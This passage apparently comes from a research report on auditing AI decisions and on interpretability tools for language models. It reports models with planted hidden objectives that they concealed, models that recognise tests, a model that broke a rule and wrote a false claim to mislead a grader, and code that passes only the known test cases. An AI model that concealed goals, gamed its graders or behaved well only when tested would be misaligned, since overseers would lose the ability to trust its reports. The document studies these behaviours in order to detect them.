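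Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require developers of black-box models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would give auditors useful evidence about the development process, because a lender, for example, would have to show that it had tried a simple scorecard before choosing a neural network.

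Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computation to build, and that companies profit from keeping models secret. Reading even the lender's simple formula would not show an auditor how postcode affects income or whether the lender tested the rating. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post hoc methods cannot certify that a decision process is fair, partly because certification requires assumptions about what causes what. An auditor would often need similar assumptions to judge the lender's readable formula.

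Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is also too strong for many audits, because an auditor rarely needs a replica of the whole model. A correct counterfactual is a true statement about one decision, and two queries to the model can confirm it. Still, Rudin's argument is strong for a lender with a few meaningful inputs, which could probably use a scorecard and avoid the question of whether explanations are faithful.

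The case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones is much weaker for large language models (LLMs). *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods but objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using an LLM to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and probabilities, to reason from them. In a decision about welfare benefits, an auditor could then inspect how employment status and income affected the result. But the LLM would still have to translate the applicant's documents into those variables, and Leonelli calls this step the most technically uncertain part of the design.

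## Whether an auditor can check explanations supplied by the developer

In a real audit, the developer often supplies the explanations, whereas the researchers who tested explanation methods computed the explanations themselves and had no stake in how they looked. The lender can choose the method, the settings and which of several explanations to hand over, and it has an incentive to hide that postcode ratings decide who gets a loan. Research has shown that developers can produce misleading explanations for biased models.

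If the lender can choose which explanation to report, the evidence is weaker even when it computes every explanation honestly. In the invented figures used earlier, a clean explanation raised the auditor's confidence that the model was sound from 80% to 84%. Suppose the lender tries three methods and reports the cleanest result. If the methods err independently, the share of unsound models with at least one clean explanation rises from 70% to 97% (1 − 0.3³), and nearly all sound models will have one too. A clean explanation then raises the auditor's confidence only to 80.4%.

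### When interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, so it has reason to pick the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has reason to pick one that is hard to contest.

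In their reading, explanations under the GDPR and the draft AI Act are meant to build trust and to let people act, for example by contesting a decision. Both aims require correct explanations. But they argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so the provider can choose among many plausible explanations without saying anything demonstrably false.

A developer can influence an explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference data and model. On the German loan data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person. In a small constructed example, changing the reference data from the whole population to the person's own group moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one input to another. The developer could also pick whichever of two equally accurate models had the more convenient explanations. On a set of diabetes records, a linear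 model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for patients on whom they agreed.

An examiner must be able to query the model to check that the explanations relate to it at all. But an examiner who can query the model can also test it for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations are then useless.

XAudit showed that truthful explanations can save an auditor hundreds of queries, and an auditor can confirm a counterfactual involving postcode with two queries, whoever supplied it. But a lender with something to hide will not supply that counterfactual. A developer's explanation is therefore much better evidence when it counts against the developer than when it counts in its favour.

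Bordt and colleagues also argue that even an examiner with the source code and training data could not say which explanation was correct. This is true for vague questions, such as which inputs were "important", but less so once the auditor has specified exactly what claim to test, for example by choosing how to fill in the inputs that SHAP hides.

### What one applicant can check

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a bouncer at a club. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will not admit it, and might blame their white shoes instead. A customer can check that she is wearing white shoes, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

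The same holds for any single decision. Among all the possible yes-or-no rules that ignore protected traits, exactly half would give this customer the answer she got. One refusal with a consistent reason therefore cannot show whether the company followed one of those rules or a discriminatory one. If Dun & Bradstreet had matched its explanation to its decision more carefully, CK would have had no inconsistency to cite.

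Several customers can do better by comparing their cases. If two people match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions, the company must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists for every model that relies on protected traits and for no model that ignores them. Testing every possible input would therefore show whether a model relies on protected traits, but this is rarely practical.

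To see how many tests a user might need, they trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and swapped protected features between real profiles. Swapping all four features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. (The average rates alone would imply fewer, about 110 and 1,700.)

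This test does not use the explanation. Researchers have long run the same paired test on landlords. A company can obstruct the test by limiting how many queries each user may send.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether a group of users, or an auditor acting for them, could check the explanations they receive. The auditor gets data on a random sample of people, including the decision and explanation each person received, but cannot choose new inputs.

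Here, a local explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. In the lender's anchor for the rejected applicant, the box is the region and "refuse everyone" is the rule. The auditor looks for other applicants in the region and checks whether the lender refused them too. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

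The difficulty depends on locality, which is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. If 1% of applicants fall in the anchor's region, 1,000 pooled records will contain about ten of them. If the share is one in a million, the records will probably contain only the original applicant, so the auditor will have nothing to compare.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two main results are

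records needed in the worst case ≥ 1 / (ε × λ^(1 − cε))

records that are always enough ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1 / (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here λ is the locality, γ is the error rate at which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is the tolerance on that rate, ε₂ is the tolerance on the final estimate, ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c is a constant. With fewer records than the lower bound, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations, even if the explanations are as simple as anchors.

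The proof also shows that an auditor cannot get round this by combining weak evidence from many regions. It uses models for which a handful of records from a region contain no information about whether its explanation is good. The upper bound comes from a simple method that splits the records in two and uses one half to check the explanations given for the other.

When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions half the size need about twice as many records. Even for a large region, with a locality of 1%, an error threshold of 10% and a 10% tolerance on that threshold, the upper bound is around a million records.

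Adding input features can make the region that each explanation covers far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere is a linear rule that applies within a ball around that point. If the ball is large, it includes a curved boundary that no linear rule can match. If it is small, it contains hardly any data. With d features, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data.

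| Inputs | Largest share of the data in a reasonably accurate explanation's region |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

Real loan data might be much easier to audit than these spheres. The anchors method tries to make its regions as large as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors on tables with few inputs. They expect the regions to be tiny for images, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it. Their analysis does not cover SHAP because SHAP gives neither a region nor a rule. Passing the check would not be enough to justify trust, because an explanation can match the model closely in its region and still mislead in some other way.

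They conclude that users and campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations cannot audit complex models, and that someone with more access must do it. Letting the auditor choose inputs would help a great deal. If the lender would approve 5% of the possible applicants in the anchor's region, an auditor who tested 59 randomly generated applicants from that region would have a 95% chance of finding at least one approval, no matter how rarely such people apply.

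### Detecting selective disclosure

A developer can hide something by choosing which true explanation to supply. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. They then use census data to examine how often an auditor could detect cherry-picking by a provider who withholds any counterfactual that changes sex, relationship or marital status.

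| What the auditor has | What the auditor can detect |
| --- | --- |
| Code, model, random seeds and stated criterion | Some cherry-picking, if the criterion separates the options clearly |
| Some of these, such as code without seeds | Little, because random variation can hide the selection |
| Explanations only | Almost nothing, unless the model is of a known simple type |

With full access, the auditor reran the procedure on ten people. When the stated criterion was distance, some of the reported counterfactuals were visibly not the best ones. When the criterion was the number of changed inputs, the auditor found no discrepancies in the ten cases and only eight after extending the check to 100 people, mainly because different counterfactuals can change equally few inputs. For example, the lender's rejected applicant at (3, 2, 0) could get the loan with one more point of income or a postcode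 rating two points higher. Each option changes a single input, so the lender could report the income change and still satisfy its criterion.

An auditor with only partial access does worse. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 people, between runs that withheld the sensitive changes and runs that did not. In 25 of them, the run that withheld the changes scored better because it changed fewer inputs on average, so an auditor looking for suspiciously poor explanations would have suspected the wrong run.

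With explanations alone, the auditor can catch a contradiction only if the developer has made a specific claim about the model. If the lender says its model uses a weighted sum, for example, a higher postcode rating cannot cause one applicant to be approved and another to be rejected. Two counterfactuals that implied both effects would prove the claim false. Without such a claim, almost any set of explanations could be genuine.

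Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation. The developer may have tried other seeds, methods or criteria first without disclosing them.

### Having the auditor compute the explanations

The most direct remedy is for the auditor to query the model and compute the explanations. The auditor then chooses the baseline, the distance measure and the applicants. With a black-box method such as LIME, the lender could still keep its formula secret.

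This still relies on the lender to return the model's real answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could tell if a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each, then trained neural networks to act as auditors. Each auditor's score was how often it rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50.

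Auditors who saw only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. A false "no" looks exactly like a true one. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The average was then still only about 0.69, although better detection methods might do more with the same access.

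The same study found that access mattered much less for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks helped most, and seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. But the estimate can't be trusted if the answers are false, so an auditor with black-box access needs an outside check on them. In the lender's case, the obvious check is to resubmit past applicants' details and compare the answers with the decisions those applicants received.

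### Fixing the method in advance

If the developer must compute the explanations, an auditor or regulator can at least remove the developer's choices about how to compute them. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare their random seeds beforehand and disclose every setting, including how much computation they used. They also want regulators to agree on standards for each field, so that all banks, for example, would use the same counterfactual method and criterion for ranking results.

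A standard might require the lender to report the nearest counterfactual, by straight-line distance, for 200 applicants whom the auditor picks. The lender could no longer try three methods and report only the cleanest result, so a clean result would regain its modest value as evidence. The AI Act also leaves a gap that such a standard would fill, because the lender can choose how to show the relevance of its inputs in the technical file.

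If lenders had to use an official explanation method, they would still choose the model, and could favour one whose explanations look good under that method. A badly chosen method would also miss the same problems at every lender. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the lender had run the required method on the model that makes its decisions.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can supply that assurance without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the lender to one set of parameters without disclosing them. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the decision and explanation came from the committed model and that the lender ran LIME as stated, and it reveals nothing else about the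 parameters.

The lender therefore cannot use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or swap models after an audit. It also cannot keep rerunning LIME until the random samples suit it. The lender commits to one random number, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines the samples, so neither side controls them.

| Cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
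| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

These figures are for the version of LIME that Yadav and colleagues favour; the slowest version took about 1.5 minutes. BorderLIME first finds a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there, which helps with applicants who are far from the cut-off. An applicant's phone could check the proofs, but producing them takes much more computation. A lender with 10,000 rejections a month would need about 195 hours on a 64-processor server like the one in the experiments.

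However, those models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. The experiments therefore show that the method is practical for a small credit model, not that it is practical for a large language model.

A valid proof shows that the developer computed the explanation correctly, but the explanation may still be unfaithful to the model. If LIME's linear rule matches the model poorly near this applicant, the proof shows only that the lender computed the rule correctly. Yadav and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by counting how often the rule and the model agreed on nearby points. They also acknowledge that the system cannot help if the developer has trained the model to have innocent-looking explanations. Ruling that out would take a further proof about the training. Even without cheating, an unsound model could happen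 to have a clean explanation, and the developer could supply a valid proof of it.

A proof can certify more than this if it compares the explanation with the best one possible. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) does this for scores that measure how much each training example influenced a model's output. Computing such scores can require an enormous amount of computation, and one earlier project trained three million small networks to produce them for a single image collection. An auditor could test the developer's scores by retraining the model on a few random subsets of the data and checking how well the scores predict the results. Scores that pass a fixed error threshold in this test may still be ten times less accurate than the best available, so the developer could adjust them and still pass.

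Their protocol instead checks that the scores are within a margin ε of the best possible scores of that type. If the developer cheats, then with high probability the auditor will either detect it or still get good scores. The number of retrainings grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on dataset size. A few hundred retrainings would be easy for the lender's small model, but even one could be infeasible for a frontier language model. The auditor would also need the training data and the exact training procedure, which developers are often as reluctant to share as the model.

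## Interpretability tools in audits of language models

The auditor of a three-input credit model has a short list of things to test, but an auditor of a large language model more often wants to know about a general tendency, such as whether the model flatters its users. Suppose the lender fine-tunes (trains further) a general-purpose language model and starts using it as a chatbot to advise customers. The auditor wants to know whether the chatbot steers people towards expensive loans.

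A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A feature attribution for one of the chatbot's replies might put most of the weight on "quickly" in a customer's request for money. The auditor would learn which words affected that reply, but not whether the chatbot favours expensive loans in other conversations, or why. Even attributions for thousands of replies could miss a tendency that appears only with certain customers, for example those who mention a bereavement, unless the auditor thought to include them.

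Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) warns that models increasingly tell tests from real use and change their responses accordingly, which weakens black-box evaluations of deception.

Interpretability tools start instead from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The four main kinds differ in what the auditor puts in and gets out.

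| Tool | What goes in | What the auditor gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one token | A short list of labelled features |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations at one token | A description in words, without asking a question |
| Model comparison | A model before and after fine-tuning | Features, words or directions that differ |

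All of these need white-box access, except for comparisons that use only the two models' output probabilities.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations, h, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

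h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. While the lender's chatbot recommends a loan, the auditor might see that features labelled "loan fees" and "persuasion" are active.

The weak point of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is the labels given to their features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards an SAE only for reproducing the activations. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the text where it is most active, so the label may describe something that merely tends to accompany what the feature represents.

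An auditor can test a feature's label by changing the feature and seeing how the output changes, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto an image of a Ferrari. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment, using features from a related tool, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such tests are convincing but take a lot of work for each prompt.

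### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The auditor could ask one what the lender's chatbot is trying to achieve. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions behind a conversation.

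The oracles were then tested on models with secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed coded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle can answer correctly without finding anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so an auditor who already has the text learns little. The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about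 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser V, turns a list of activations h into a few short passages of text, z. A second copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the average of

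‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. Their NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

This formula does not require an NLA's description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

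Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. They worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will treat a description as the model's own account of its thinking, or the lack of one as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can reply with experiments in which they edited the descriptions. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, converted the edit into a change in activations, and applied it to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects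 the answer, but say this state might represent the task instructions rather than a belief.

Later tests partly support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used NLAs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Every measure of usefulness improved early in training, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One measure that declined was how well the descriptions revealed a book's historical period. A better reconstruction score is therefore not enough to show that an NLA has become more useful to an auditor.

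The same study also found benefits. In nearly every test, Qwen judged an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the author's text. When a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, Qwen sometimes invented a record, and descriptions of its activations at that point included phrases such as "mock license records". But none of the improvements to the method made it much better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

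Compute also limits what an auditor can examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of a conversation to choose which tokens to explain. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens was nearly as likely to produce a description of the threat as explaining all of them.

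### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the lender fine-tuned an open model to make its chatbot, the auditor can compare the original and fine-tuned models, which researchers call model diffing. The auditor might run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other, or subtract the parameters directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. This can reveal changes too small to affect the models' replies, even on text unrelated to the behaviour in question.

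The differences between a model's activations before and after training can be easy to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues gave an activation oracle these differences for a model trained on risky financial advice. The oracle identified the subject of the training even though the prompt was innocuous. An auditor could do the same with the lender's chatbot if the lender disclosed which model it had started from.

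If the auditor trains a separate SAE on each model, the two dictionaries may differ for reasons other than the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy that starts with the original model's SAE and adapts it in stages to the new data and the new model. A feature that appears only after the SAE has adapted to both probably came from the fine-tuning.

It is hard to say which kind of comparison works best. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers have tested one parameter-based method by whether it stops individual requests that trigger a planted behaviour, and it stopped up to 100% of them with fewer than 1% false alarms. They have tested a leading activation-based method by how well an AI agent can use it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. These results measure different things, so an auditor can't use them to choose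 between the methods.

### The 2025 auditing game

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a behaviour that someone else has planted. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The researchers set out to give the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the objective of getting high scores from reward models, which developers use during training to score a chatbot's replies in imitation of human judgement. They taught the target that reward models have 52 fictional biases, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired the general objective, though it did not admit this when asked.

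Four teams investigated the target without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Their access to the model varied, and three teams had a representative sample of the training data while the fourth had none. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

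The successful teams all found the small set of training documents that described the biases. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one linked to those documents. Anthropic later used the same sentence to search the training data by meaning and found the documents just as well, so the team's success does not show that the SAE extracted hidden knowledge.

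The SAE did help when the starting point was a recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette turned up only other recipes, but features for reward-model biases were active while the model was writing such a recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that the game did not settle whether interpretability helps real audits. Only four teams took part, so the failure of the one without access to the data is weak evidence by itself. A more serious limitation is that the successful teams relied on a few revealing documents, which may not exist for a real fault.

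Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the same target to AI agents, which can play the game many times, and withheld the training data from some of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agents without the data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that linked this to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on general text revealed individual biases but not what connected them.

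NLAs provided no benefit when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the relevant documents, because the agents often found them almost immediately. The choice of layer, or stage of the model's computation, also mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models, and an auditor of a real model would not know in advance which layer to read.

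With a success rate of 15%, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If 20% of models have one and the tool never raises a false alarm, an unsuccessful search would raise the auditor's confidence that a model has none from 80% to only about 82%.

### AuditBench

Tests on a single target model cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 targets built from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. None readily discloses its behaviour when questioned, though some are more resistant than others.

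The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. It investigated each target 16 times in each configuration and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
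| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With text completion, the target continues a passage of ordinary text instead of replying as an assistant, which may reveal things that it would not say in conversation. The helper model writes many varied openings, and the investigator reads the target's continuations. This worked best on models trained on documents, partly because continuing text resembles how they learned the behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models that resisted questioning less strongly.

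The five tools that read or changed the target's internals also raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Success stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations with the same level of resistance. On models that resisted more strongly, the tools reduced success by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points.

Tools that read a model's internals helped a lot with a few behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompting tools with helpers did slightly better, at 15. None of the internals-reading tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When that model wrote the user's messages itself, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and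 the investigator used this to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later applied model comparison to the same targets. One method, which kept only the dominant direction of the change in parameters, did substantially better than the baseline on models trained on documents but stayed near it on those trained on conversations. A method using only output probabilities performed equally well and could also work without the original model.

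These success rates are better than those in the reward-model game, but they don't account for false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a sound model. It also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and a run can include as many as nine alongside a right one. Even if there were no false alarms, an unsuccessful search would raise an auditor's confidence that a model is sound from 80% to about 86% with chat alone and 90% with the best tool.

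### Evidence that investigators fail to use

Some tools produced accurate evidence in AuditBench but did not help the investigator succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

The investigator often barely used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Without the helper, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the version with a helper reliably revealed. The helper seems to have worked mainly by doing the repetitive prompting that the investigator neglected.

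Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator then followed up. When it had summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

The investigator sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model handled impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the known test cases. An SAE showed active features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

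Because of these failures, a test of a tool's output alone can overstate the tool's value. Auditors choosing a tool should therefore test it together with the people or agents who will use it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helpers may then matter less.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The success rates apply to real audits only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident. Planted ones may be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow task leaves obvious marks. A tendency that develops gradually over months of varied training might not leave such marks.

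*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. The paper re-examined two published sets of model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a fault in order to study it. In one set, the models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by another method, which repaired much of the damage. They then tested the logit lens, a tool that translates activations partway through a model into the words they would predict. The tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so an auditor who judged it by the damaged models would have underrated it.

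Wang and colleagues also built models with medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They chose 163 that reliably showed the intended bias and gave them to an AI auditor. Among the models with the racial bias, the internals revealed more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the models biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, the internals revealed less in those with better chat ability. So no simple correction would turn a success rate on damaged models into one for realistic models.

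The usefulness of white-box tools also depended on the bias. All three helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Black-box audits did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

These relationships are correlations, and the study did not compare planted biases with natural ones. It shows that how researchers build a test model can affect which tools seem to work, but it does not show whether published success rates are too high or too low for real faults. Tests on behaviours that nobody planted give better evidence on that question.

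### Use before release

Developers have also used these tools on their own models. In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before release, using AI investigators whose tools included interpretability methods. The best-documented findings are from 2026, and most involve NLAs.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began, often before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers confirmed the explanation in the data. The investigation required access to both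 the model's internals and its training data.

NLAs also changed how Anthropic interpreted its safety tests. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model internally represented the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The measure fell when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model's activations towards test awareness.

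Šekrst and Geld object that the internal state might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The finding matters either way, because a model that distinguishes tests from real use could behave well only in tests. The percentages are rough, because researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 sampled tokens had a suspicious description, and sampling more tokens would probably have raised the count.

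Other findings concerned concealment. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored shortcuts for a series of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar unstated reasoning about graders while training Claude Opus 4.8.

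It is less clear whether internal evidence has affected release decisions. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools. It also reports that interpretability methods regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment that the model's written reasoning did not show, but that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic then decided against general release because of the model's greatly increased capabilities. When it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither stated reason involved evidence from the models' internals.

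Outside auditors have had little opportunity to check the internal findings. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Fable 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's published documentation was but did not evaluate the models.

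Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and several NLAs for open models, so outsiders can test the method, but outsiders cannot use it on Claude without access to its activations. When the researchers tried the odd-number experiment through Claude's public interface, the behaviour did not seem to recur, so an outside auditor might not have seen the behaviour at all.

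## Whether explanations predict what a language model will do

An outside auditor who cannot read a model's activations can still test explanations of its behaviour, because most explanations imply how the model would behave in other cases. Suppose the lender's chatbot recommends an expensive short-term loan and explains that the customer needs the money tomorrow. If that is the real reason, a customer who can wait a month should get different advice. The auditor can test this by changing only that detail and asking again.

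Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, made this idea into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets somebody predict a model's outputs on changed inputs. (With the nearest-input counterfactuals discussed earlier, the changed input is itself the explanation. Here it tests one.)

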